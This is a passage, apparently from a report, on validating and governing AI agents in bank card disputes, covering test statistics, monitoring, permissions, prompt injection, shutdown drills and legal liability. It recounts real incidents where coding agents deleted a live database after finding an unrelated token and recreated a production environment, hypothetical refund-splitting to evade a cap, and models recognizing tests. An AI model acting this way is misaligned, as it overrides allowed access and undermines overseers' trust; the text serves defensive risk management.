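| The receipt contradicts the merchant's record | Ask for more evidence or hand over the case | The agent read both documents |

Hsu and colleagues want banks to set minimum results before testing, so that validators cannot use a good average to excuse a critical failure. An agent that decides 990 of 1,000 cases correctly has a 99% success rate, even if it once tried to split a $620 refund to get around the cap. Validators should count that attempt as a failure even if the refund system blocked it, because the same attempt might succeed after someone changes the system's settings.

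When an owner proposes that employees approve each refund, the employees become part of the system under test. Validators can plant incorrect refunds among the agent's proposals and use software to block payment of any that employees approve. If employees catch only 60 out of 100 planted errors, the committee can judge how much to rely on their approval.

Scoring the results is expensive. If an experienced employee needs 15 minutes to judge a case, 3,000 cases take 750 hours and cost $30,000 at $40 an hour. Software can cheaply check amounts, accounts and caps, but it can't check whether a refusal was reasonable or a letter was clear. Many teams use another language model as a judge for such questions. Payzun and colleagues warn that these judges can favor long answers, confident citations and text from their own model family, and that several judges may make the same mistake. They recommend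 comparing the judges' scores with those of human experts and sending disagreements to a person.

Banks can also use agents for validation work, but they need a fair comparison to tell whether the agents help. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that comparing an agent with manual work credits the agent with gains that come from digitized files and ordinary automated tests. An agent could even get credit for repeating a discrepancy that a simple test had already reported. The better comparison is with a validation process that has the same automation but no agent.

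No set of test cases covers every situation an agent may face. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that analysts generally cannot list an agent's dangerous scenarios in advance. The practitioner quintona notes in *Agent Risk Management* that realistic test environments are also hard to build. A bank can partly avoid this problem by using shadow mode, in which the agent proposes decisions on real cases while employees continue to make them. A month in shadow mode gives validators 10,000 comparisons, and they need to study mainly those where the agent and the employee disagreed. They should also sample the agreements, because both may be wrong. Shadow mode can't reveal faults in the payment itself or how customers respond to the agent's letters.

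### How many tests are enough

Suppose the disputes agent completes 300 test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and at higher failure rates it would be smaller. Validators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the agent handles 10,000 cases a month, it could still make up to about 100 wrong decisions a month at that rate.

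The upper bound *p* after *n* tests without a failure solves the equation (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *n* is large, *p* is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong cases a month this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

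The figure for ten tests comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which examines a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. The paper also faults the rule because, if a human reviewer was rejecting the agent's bad proposals, a run of approved cases is evidence about the reviewer, whom the bank will remove once the agent acts alone.

Good agents will often fail a requirement of 3,000 clean tests. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, would still make at least one error in 3,000 tests about 78% of the time. For ordinary mistakes, the bank can instead run about 4,700 tests and allow one failure, which supports the same 0.1% bound. It can still require no failures for serious errors, such as paying the wrong customer.

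Testing cannot show that an agent is extremely reliable. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. For a limit that the agent must never exceed, such as the $500 cap, the bank should rely on the refund system to block larger payments, and it should test that system directly.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running 30 disputes ten times each produces 300 results but covers only 30 disputes. If the agent handles all of them correctly, the upper bound on the share of disputes it cannot handle is about 10%, not 1%. The repeated runs still help show whether the agent's answers vary.

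The mix of cases in the sample matters too. If 5% of disputes involve foreign-currency receipts, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. MRM found that the disputes agent decides 6% of such cases wrongly, but at that error rate the agent would still have about a 40% chance of getting all 15 right. Validators should test extra cases of any type they are worried about and report those results separately. Even a sample that perfectly matched last year's disputes would not cover types of fraud that emerge later.

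The scoring must also be accurate. If a judge detects only 80% of wrong decisions and finds none in 300 tests, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is about 1.25%.

### When small errors add up

The disputes agent might take ten steps to settle a claim. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, all ten succeed about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). Out of 10,000 cases a month, about 960 would have at least one failed step. For all ten steps to succeed 99% of the time, each would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

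Errors are seldom independent. A blurred receipt might cause the agent to misread the date, amount and merchant in the same case. If all the errors fell on the same 1% of cases, the agent would complete 99% of cases correctly. The agent may also recover from an error, for example by repeating a failed search. Either way, multiplying the steps' success rates makes the agent look worse than it is.

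The calculation can also be too optimistic if validators measured each step separately, starting from a tidy file they prepared. In live work, each step starts from whatever the previous one left behind. If the messier files reduce the success rate per step from 99% to 97%, the agent completes only 74% of cases without an error. Validators therefore need to measure complete runs and use the step rates mainly to find where errors start.

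Dependence between steps matters just as much in tests that validators want the agent to fail, such as whether it could complete a prohibited task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start an agent at each stage ten times, and it fails all 40 attempts. The paper then calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use while keeping its chance of completing the task to at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points, which the tests cannot check.

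### Monitoring actions after launch

Once the agent is live, validators watch its actions as well as its results. They can track how often it refuses claims, how much it pays, how many searches it makes per case, how often it hands cases to employees, and how often another system blocks it. If it normally hands over 8% of cases and that falls to 2% in a week when the claims look the same as usual, it is probably deciding cases it used to pass on. Validators can then investigate before any customer complains.

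The bank can measure the error rate by having employees re-examine 20 randomly chosen cases a day, which takes about five hours. At an error rate of 1%, they would expect to find one or two errors a week. If the rate rose to 5%, they would expect seven. An alarm set at four errors a week would go off about one week in twenty while the rate was still 1%, but would have a 92% chance of catching the rise in its first full week.

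A sample this small will usually miss rare, serious errors. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. To catch rare events, the bank needs automatic checks on every case, such as an alert whenever two refunds go to the same claim.

Johnson, in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, goes further and argues that banks and regulators should rely less on validation before launch and more on continuous monitoring and later audits. She writes for the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group whose members would benefit from earlier launches. Case volumes partly support her argument, since the disputes agent handles 3,000 real cases in nine days, more than many banks would test beforehand. But any mistakes in those cases affect real customers. Monitoring is a reasonable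 substitute for some testing when the bank can find and reverse the errors, but a poor one for the agent that deletes dispute files, because the evidence is gone by the time the alert arrives.

### When the same case gets different answers

A statistical model usually gives the same score to the same charge, but a language model may not, even with settings meant to remove randomness. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested five models on financial tasks in 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and setting. With randomness turned off, two small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, gave fully consistent outputs, while a model with 120 billion parameters was only 12.5% consistent. Five models are too few to show that size causes inconsistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so the paper goes too far in recommending the small models for all regulated tasks.

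How consistent an agent appears also depends on what validators compare. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 recorded runs of agents on made-up compliance and data tasks. One agent configuration reached the same decision every time on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order every time on only 26%. In one case, the agent reached identical decisions after different searches and calls for help. The disputes agent could similarly refuse two customers' identical claims after an employee had looked at only one of them.

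*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study of six models on 19 tasks, in which agents mostly used tools in the same order from run to run (average similarity 0.87). The inputs they gave those tools varied more (consistency 0.69). The order of tools predicted whether a task succeeded, but the inputs did not. That result may not hold for a bank's payments, where the inputs include the amount and the account number. Validators can let the agent search records in any order but require it to enter the same refund amount in every run.

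### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can improve a language model overall and still make the disputes agent worse. Payzun and colleagues note that a newer model may score higher on benchmarks but differ in how often it refuses requests or how reliably it uses tools. They advise testing any replacement model on cases the old one handled correctly, on known failures and on high-risk scenarios.

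The smaller the change a bank wants to detect, the more cases the retest needs. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 1% to 5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, validators need about 300 cases for each version. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 cases for each version, and even that smaller increase would add 100 wrong decisions a month. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds the same pattern in benchmark scores, where detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about nine runs of each agent and a difference of one point takes 36.

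Retests often produce unclear results, and the bank should decide in advance how to treat them. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents, adds "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail. In its example, an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the lower end of the confidence interval is 78.9%, so the agent has neither passed nor clearly failed. If the agent pays customers, the bank should respond to an inconclusive result by running more tests and keeping the old version in use meanwhile.

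The bank can keep the old version only if the supplier allows it and announces changes. Some changes arrive without notice, and the bank can look for them by running the same 50 cases through the agent every night in a test environment. Because the agent's answers vary even when nothing has changed, validators first need a few weeks of results to learn how much variation is normal. They would then notice if the agent refused ten more claims than usual one night, but 50 cases are too few to detect a small decline in performance.

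### Agents that feed one another

A group of agents may be able to do something that none of them can do alone. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. A validator who tested each agent separately would find that none can both look up a customer and send that customer money, although the three together can. Hsu and colleagues recommend testing the whole chain and recording what it can do as a whole.

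A useful test is to plant an error at the start of a chain of agents and see how far it travels. Validators could change the amount on a receipt from $80 to $800 and check whether the disputes agent, the accounting agent or the agent that writes to the customer flags the error. If all three run on the same language model, they may make the same mistake, so the later agents may not catch what the first one missed. Validators also have to repeat the test when any agent in the chain changes, even if the disputes agent stays the same.

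Testing every chain becomes impractical when staff can build agents themselves. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on a shared platform. Their answer is to test the platform's limits first, such as which tools its agents can use and which data they can reach. Each agent inherits those limits, so validators can concentrate on the few whose work could do serious harm. A fault in the platform would affect all the agents, so the platform's tests need to be especially thorough.

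### Models that recognize a test

Validation depends on an agent behaving the same way in tests as it does at work. Developers and government testers have found that recent frontier models often recognize when they are being evaluated, and some mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning.

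Whether an agent recognizes that it is being tested probably matters little for ordinary errors. An agent that can't read a blurred receipt will misread it either way. Recognition matters more for prohibited actions. If an agent avoids splitting refunds only when a case looks artificial, 3,000 tests without a split refund are weak evidence of what it will do with real customers.

Validators can make tests harder to recognize by using real past disputes with the customers' details replaced, in an environment that closely copies the bank's systems. An invented customer called Test User with a round $100 claim makes the test obvious. Shadow mode is more realistic because it uses real cases. After launch, validators can compare the agent's behavior on similar test and live cases. If it asks for help with 8% of the test cases and 3% of the live ones, the bank should stop relying on the test results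 until someone can explain the difference.

### How far MRM's authority should reach

Banks disagree about whether model risk teams should be able to veto an agent, should test only its underlying language model, or should leave agents to the operational risk team.

IBM Promontory, a consultancy, argues for a broad role for model risk management (MRM), calling it the "primary governance anchor" for agents. MRM already measures how far a model's results depart from what the bank expects, and the same approach can cover an agent's actions. IBM Promontory accepts that most failures will show up as operational events, such as a duplicate payment. It therefore proposes that MRM identify what could go wrong and which controls the agent needs, while operational risk teams handle the incidents.

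Critics reply that a valid model can still take an unauthorized action. In Cognitive World's *Agentic AI Fails in the Layer SR 26-2 Left to You*, Maureen Doyle-Spare imagines an agent that moves money between a bank's accounts. The treasury, risk, accounting and reporting systems each define "available" funds differently. The agent combines these into a new definition that no treasurer or risk officer approved, and transfers the money. Model risk staff find no wrong output, operational risk staff no broken process, and conduct risk staff no person who misbehaved.

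Something similar could happen with card disputes. A merchant's system may mark a purchase as "refunded" when the merchant sends the money, while the bank's system does so only when the money arrives. If the agent relies on the merchant's record, it could reject a dispute from a customer who is still waiting for $80. Doyle-Spare's example is hypothetical, and she promotes her own control system as the solution. Her objection is strong against validation that checks only the model's output, but weaker against validation of the whole system, which can include cases where two records use the same word differently. Validators still have to think of those cases, and someone in the business has to decide which definition is correct.

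A bank needs to test each agent itself, although one validation of the language model could serve dozens of agents and save work. Testing only the model would miss the duplicate payments, the conflicting definitions and any excessive permissions. The bank can still reuse the model's test results as evidence for each agent.

The case for operational risk is that many agent failures don't look like model errors. quintona's examples include an agent that touches the wrong system, starts a process too early or fails to stop. Operational risk staff know how to record losses and restore a service, but estimating an error rate from a sample is closer to MRM's expertise. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, treats the agent as a model under MRM but uses the type of risk to decide who must act on a finding. For the disputes agent, a high rate of wrong refusals would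 go to MRM and compliance, and a payment system that stops responding would go to operational risk.

The power of model risk management (MRM) to block high-tier agents is therefore justified if the MRM team tests the whole system and leaves incidents to operational risk. Before testing, MRM should also state what failure rate it will accept and how many test cases it needs. No finite number of tests can show that an agent never fails, so without a stated standard MRM could always ask for more tests.

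## What the security team reviews and can block

In many companies, the security team has the strongest veto in practice because it controls the agent's logins. When legal or model risk staff block the disputes agent, the block works only if other people respect it. But if security never issues a login for the refund system, the agent can't pay anyone, whatever the risk committee has decided. Security staff can also cancel a login after launch, often within minutes.

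The security team's veto over access works only if the agent can't find another way in. Large companies have passwords and keys scattered through settings files, scripts and old logs, and an agent that can search files may come across one that nobody meant to give it. An accident in April 2026 began when an agent found one like this.

### Two accidents

On 24 April, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to run reservations and payments. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is used for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's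 hosting provider. To do so, it searched for an access token, which works like a key, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete databases.

Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation. The backups visible to PocketOS also disappeared, and the newest one left was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

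Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite. The token gave far more access than the work required, but he and Crane disagree about whether it could have been narrower. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab says this one covered the whole account and that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project, though he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

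Two approval steps were missing. Nobody checked what the token could do before PocketOS stored it where an agent could read it, and neither company required a person to confirm the deletion. PocketOS had written rules against destructive commands, but they were part of the agent's instructions and could not block anything.

In the essay *9 seconds*, mhsu2112, who has worked as a financial regulator, argues that the danger existed before the agent did, because anyone with the same token, including a thief, could have deleted the same data. PocketOS thought it was running a development assistant confined to testing, but the agent could reach live systems. The writer used AI and public sources to produce the accident report behind the essay and calls its findings provisional, but the accounts from both companies support this diagnosis. A bank should therefore set an agent's risk tier according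 to every credential it can reach, including those it was never meant to use.

The second accident happened at Amazon in December 2025. Engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report summarized by Reuters. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the Financial Times that the AI tools had the same permissions as an engineer and that the changes went through without a second person's approval, according to Particle News.

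Amazon blames the outage on misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool. It says the outage was extremely limited, affecting one service that customers use to track their spending. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to prefer this explanation, while the newspaper relied on unnamed employees. The dispute matters little to a security reviewer, because both versions describe access that was too broad. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the missing step was a second person's approval.

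### Whose login the agent uses

The bank could launch the disputes agent most quickly by letting it use an employee's login. The account already exists, and the agent could do only what the employee may do. But the refund system would then record both the agent's payments and the employee's under her name. If a suspicious refund turned up, she could say the agent made it, and the bank couldn't prove otherwise. Security staff call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it.

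If an employee who shares her login with the agent is promoted, the agent gains her new permissions without anyone authorizing them. If the bank has to disable the login quickly to stop the agent, it locks her out as well. A shared login can also defeat human approval. When the agent proposes a refund and she approves it from the same account, the refund system can't distinguish them, so the agent could approve its own proposals.

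NIST's August post *Back to the Future* says employees and customers already share credentials with agents widely. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Nobody can hold an account called "disputes-agent-01" responsible for a loss, so the bank's inventory should link the account to the head of card disputes, and security should suspend it if she leaves and nobody takes over.

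Some agents, such as an assistant that drafts memos from customer files, work for one employee at a time. Such an agent can have its own identity and act on behalf of a named employee, with both names in the records. It should have access only to what both it and the employee are allowed to see. Otherwise a junior clerk could use the assistant to read files that are closed to her.

The security team also reviews the agent's credentials. Many agents use a key that works for months for anyone who has it, and NIST warns that such keys are often left unprotected in settings files and logs. The disputes agent could instead receive a new token for each claim, valid for 15 minutes and only for the card in dispute, so a thief could do little with a stolen one. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

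NIST's advice on agents specifically is less complete. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) asked the public basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project starts with agents inside a company and leaves outside agents for later, so a bank whose customers give their passwords to shopping or budgeting agents will have to manage without NIST's advice on them for now.

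### Narrowing the permissions

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) applies this principle to agents. This voluntary guide is mainly for organizations that train or test advanced agents, but the three US agencies say it may also suit companies that deploy them. They advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The PocketOS agent, for example, found and exploited a forgotten token with no attacker involved.

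Booth and colleagues ask how a company can set least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do. This is a serious problem for a general office assistant, but card disputes follow a routine. Engineers can record which systems the agent uses in shadow mode, and security can remove access to the rest. The request and the result might look like this:

| What the engineers request | What could go wrong | What security allows |
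|---|---|---|
| Read all customer records | The agent exposes mortgage files or medical payments | Read the claim, its receipts and transactions on the disputed card |
| Pay refunds to any account | Someone tricks the agent into paying a thief | Refund only the card that paid the disputed charge |
| Pay up to $5,000, as a supervisor can | One error costs ten times the approved cap | Pay no more than the disputed charge, and never more than $500 |
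| Update customer details | A thief has replacement cards sent to a new address | Read the name and address, with no power to change them |
| Send messages to any address | The agent sends private data outside the bank | Write only to the contact details on file |
| Browse the internet | The agent reads hostile text or uploads data | Connect only to a short list of the bank's own systems |

The refund system and the other systems have to enforce the restrictions in the right-hand column. If the bank relies only on instructions telling the agent never to change an address, it repeats PocketOS's mistake.

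Restricting refunds to the original card removes most of the reward for an outside thief, who would only be sending money back to the victim. It does much less against a dishonest customer, because the original card is her own. Linking the refund to the disputed charge limits her gain, so if she manipulates the agent over an $80 purchase, she gets at most $80.

Reviewing permissions one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. An agent that can read private data, receives text from strangers and can write to outside addresses could be made to leak that data, though each permission looks ordinary on its own. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may count the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface (the points an attacker could exploit) under the OCC's examiner framework.

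### Separating the proposal from the payment

Even with narrow permissions, the disputes agent shouldn't hold the credential that moves money. It can send a claim number and a proposed amount to a separate program, which checks the proposal and makes the payment with its own credential. This program is ordinary software that applies fixed rules. It checks that the claim is open and hasn't already been refunded, that the amount doesn't exceed the original charge or the cap, and that the payment won't put the daily total over its limit. It never reads the receipt, so text in a receipt can't change how it applies these rules.

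The agent can still settle a case in minutes under this arrangement, because an employee doesn't have to approve each refund. But the arrangement doesn't catch bad judgment. If the agent accepts a false $80 claim, the program will pay it because the proposed refund breaks no rule.

A person should still confirm a few actions. Crane argues that a destructive command must require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to someone's phone. NIST cautions against asking too often, and compares agents that do so to attackers who flood a user with login requests until the user accepts one. A bank could reserve confirmation for rare actions, such as raising the agent's cap or deleting a case file.

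A delay can provide some of the same protection. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the interface the agent used did not. After the accident, Railway extended the delay to that interface. The bank could similarly hold the day's refunds until evening. Customers would wait a few hours longer, but staff could cancel a suspicious batch before any money moved.

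### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, someone who controls part of that material writes text that the model follows as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker writes to the agent and indirect when the attacker puts the text in a document or web page the agent will read later.

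The disputes agent reads claims and receipts from strangers, so security should assume that some will contain hostile instructions. A filter for these instructions helps, but attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Booth and colleagues sensibly ask both how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage once it has happened.

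The bank can limit the damage by splitting the work between two components. The first reads the receipt and passes on only a date, an amount and a merchant name, in fixed formats. The second decides the claim without receiving the original text. A sentence hidden in the receipt therefore can't reach the second component, although a forged amount still can. The second component also misses useful details, such as a handwritten note that the goods arrived broken. An employee can handle those cases.

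Reviewers can then ask what would happen if an attacker controlled the agent completely. With the permissions in the table, the attacker could approve false claims up to the daily limit, refuse valid ones, and see the transactions on cards in dispute. They couldn't redirect money, change an address or open a mortgage file. If the bank can't accept these risks, it should remove more permissions, because no filter is dependable enough to justify keeping them.

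### Records that the agent can't alter

If something goes wrong, investigators need to know what the agent read, which tools it called, what it sent to those tools, and under whose authority it acted. Booth and colleagues want tamper-proof logs that let companies trace each action to the agent and to the person who authorized it. The disputes agent should therefore send its records to a system where it can add entries but can't edit or delete them. The refund system should keep its own log, so that investigators can compare the two.

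An agent's explanation of its own behavior is a poor substitute for a record of its actions. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the data, it listed the rules it had broken, and he called this a confession. But a language model asked for an explanation will write a plausible one whether or not it matches what caused the action. The command that reached Railway is much better evidence of what the agent did.

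Logs create their own risk because they can contain card numbers and working tokens. The security team should make sure the system masks both before storing an entry, and should give investigators access to the logs without opening them to every engineer.

### A stop that works

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend building mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and practicing their use. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC likewise suggests that banks test how they would suspend their more consequential agents and recover afterwards. If a shutdown mechanism is untested, the engineer on duty may lack permission to use it, or it may shut off the agent's screen while the agent's payments continue.

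The simplest way to stop the disputes agent is to cancel its credentials, but some systems accept a cancelled token until it expires. If the tokens last an hour, the agent could keep working for up to an hour after the cancellation. At its usual pace of about 14 cases an hour and the maximum of $500 each, it could pay out another $7,000. Tokens that expire sooner reduce this risk, and so does a switch in the payment program that rejects every new proposal.

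A drill can measure the delay in stopping the agent. Staff run the agent on invented claims in a test environment, someone orders a stop, and the team records when the last payment goes through. They also check for unfinished cases, such as a customer who has received a refund but no letter, and for proposals waiting in a queue that would be paid as soon as the agent restarted. The conditions of the approval specify which managers may order a stop, and the night staff need to know who they are before a stop is needed.

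No person could have stopped the PocketOS agent in nine seconds. If a fault made the disputes agent work through a backlog of claims, paying out $500 every second, it would reach its $40,000 daily limit in 80 seconds, probably before anyone had read the alert. For failures this fast, the bank depends on automatic limits and on being able to undo the damage. Having a person who can stop the agent helps mainly with slower faults, such as a rising number of wrong refusals.

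### When the business wants more access

The head of card disputes will see many of these restrictions as extra work for her staff. Suppose the rule about original cards sends 300 cases a month to employees because the customer's card account has closed. At 15 minutes each, the cases take 75 hours a month, which costs $3,000 at $40 an hour. Removing the rule would save $36,000 a year, but a single day of fraud at the agent's limit could cost $40,000, and the bank might not recover money sent elsewhere.

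The two sides can often agree once the business says what task it needs to do instead of what access it wants. Here, the refund system could also allow payments to another account that the same customer has held at the bank for at least a year. If that covers 240 of the 300 cases, employees handle only the other 60, and the agent still can't pay a stranger.

Amazon and Railway responded differently to their accidents. Amazon added a human reviewer, which slows every change to a live system. Railway still let users delete their data but gave them two days to change their minds, which causes them almost no inconvenience when the deletion is correct. Railway's solution is usually better when an action can be made reversible, while Amazon's suits actions that nobody can undo.

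Pressure from management can settle a deployment decision before anyone discusses it. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. There is no evidence that the target caused the December incident. But NIST observes that companies eager to show a return on AI are falling back on shared and long-lived credentials, which are the fastest way to get an agent working.

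The security team can discourage these shortcuts by granting safe access quickly. It might prepare a few standard sets of permissions, such as one for agents that only read and draft, and grant them the same day. An agent's owner who needs broader permissions would go through the full review. This would leave reviewers more time for agents that move money and give employees less reason to lend an agent their own login.

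The security team can also delay an agent without formally blocking it, by leaving the request for the agent's login in a queue after the risk committee has approved the agent. The bank's review deadlines should therefore also cover issuing credentials.

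## What legal, compliance and vendor reviewers decide

If legal and compliance staff find that an agent would break the law, nobody in the company may overrule them, although they can't cancel the agent's login. If its actions would be lawful but risky, they can only advise. Reviewers therefore have to state clearly whether they are blocking or advising.

Suppose the head of card disputes wants the agent to refuse every claim without a receipt. US credit card rules don't let a bank refuse a claim automatically just because the customer didn't supply a document, so the lawyers block the launch until she drops the idea. She also wants the agent to write its own letters, which no rule forbids. The lawyers warn that the agent might promise a customer something the bank never meant to offer, and the head of retail banking decides whether to accept that risk.

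Some findings are harder to sort because lawyers disagree about what the law requires. According to Morrison Foerster's account of the OCC's examiner framework, AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations but can make it harder to see how they apply or to notice a violation. When the law is unclear, the lawyers can estimate how likely the bank is to lose in court and what that would cost. The risk committee can then decide whether to accept the risk.

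### When a company answers for its agent

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site ruled out applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

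The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless, inaccurate statement that a customer reasonably relied on and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

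The Air Canada decision carries little weight as precedent, and the airline defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so a bank with good test records would have a better defense.

Later rulings in Germany reached similar conclusions. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a cosmetic practice whose chatbot falsely called its two doctors specialists. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors, who are the company's managing directors, responsible for the chatbot's claims, but allowed an appeal. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that in June a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check for themselves. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316,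 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A chatbot had invented a university campus and promised a user compensation if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the AI could not make a binding promise by itself and that its developer had not authorized it to make one, according to Sixth Tone. Gowling WLG reports that the judgment is final and that Chinese courts look for fault by the provider. The case is quite different from a card dispute handled by an AI agent, because the bank has appointed that agent to settle claims, while nobody had put the chatbot in charge of paying compensation.

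American lawyers approach the question through agency law, the law on when one party's acts bind another. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* distinguishes actual authority, which is what the business allowed the chatbot to do, from apparent authority, which depends on what the business led customers to believe. Suppose the disputes agent writes to a customer that the bank will refund $620. It has no actual authority to promise that amount, because its cap is $500. But the customer doesn't know about the cap and received the letter through the bank's official channel, so she could argue that the agent had apparent authority. The refund system would block the payment, but the bank might still owe her the money.

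Capping the payments an agent can make therefore doesn't limit what it can promise. The bank can reduce the risk by having ordinary software copy the refund amount from the refund system into an approved letter.

Agents can also form contracts. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Courts still have to decide when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

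A company that sends an agent to another company's website may be responsible for the access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) covers a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose agent shops for customers on Amazon's site. In August, a US appeals court lifted an injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that the user who gave the agent its task had accessed Amazon's computers. The ruling helps developers, but companies should be cautious about sending purchasing agents to websites that forbid them. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction under two computer-misuse laws, so it doesn't settle whether such visits break a website's terms.

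### What the bank owes a customer it refuses

When the disputes agent refuses a claim, federal payment rules determine what the bank must do next. Regulation E covers debit cards and Regulation Z covers credit cards, so the agent has to follow both.

| | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 10 business days, or up to 90 days for card purchases if the bank credits the account in the meantime | Two billing cycles, and never more than 90 days |
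| The disputed money | The customer gets a provisional credit if the bank needs longer | The customer may withhold the disputed amount |
| If the bank refuses | Written findings within three business days of finishing the investigation | Written reasons |
| Evidence | The documents the bank relied on, if the customer asks | Copies of the documentary evidence, if the customer asks |
| Records of compliance | Two years | Two years |

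An agent that decides in minutes will easily meet these deadlines, but the cases it passes to employees are more likely to run late. If it passes on 8% of its cases, 800 a month join a queue, and the time limit for each has been running since the customer gave notice. Compliance staff should check that time the agent spends waiting for a receipt also counts toward the limit.

The refusal letter has to give the bank's real findings, so the agent should record its finding and the documents it used before a person or software writes the letter. The bank then has the evidence ready if the customer asks for it.

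Reviewers should also look closely at refusals for "insufficient evidence". If a customer says she never authorized a charge and the case reaches court, the bank generally has to prove that she did. An agent that refuses claims whenever the evidence is thin wrongly puts the burden of proof on the customer.

Breaking these rules can cost the bank far more than the refund. For debit cards, a customer who sues successfully can recover $100 to $1,000 on top of actual losses and legal costs. If half of the agent's 100 monthly errors are wrong refusals, the bank keeps $4,000 that belongs to customers. If all 50 refusals involved debit cards and the bank broke the rules each time, individual lawsuits could cost it another $50,000. A wrong answer after a proper investigation is not always a violation, so the bank has good reason to document each investigation.

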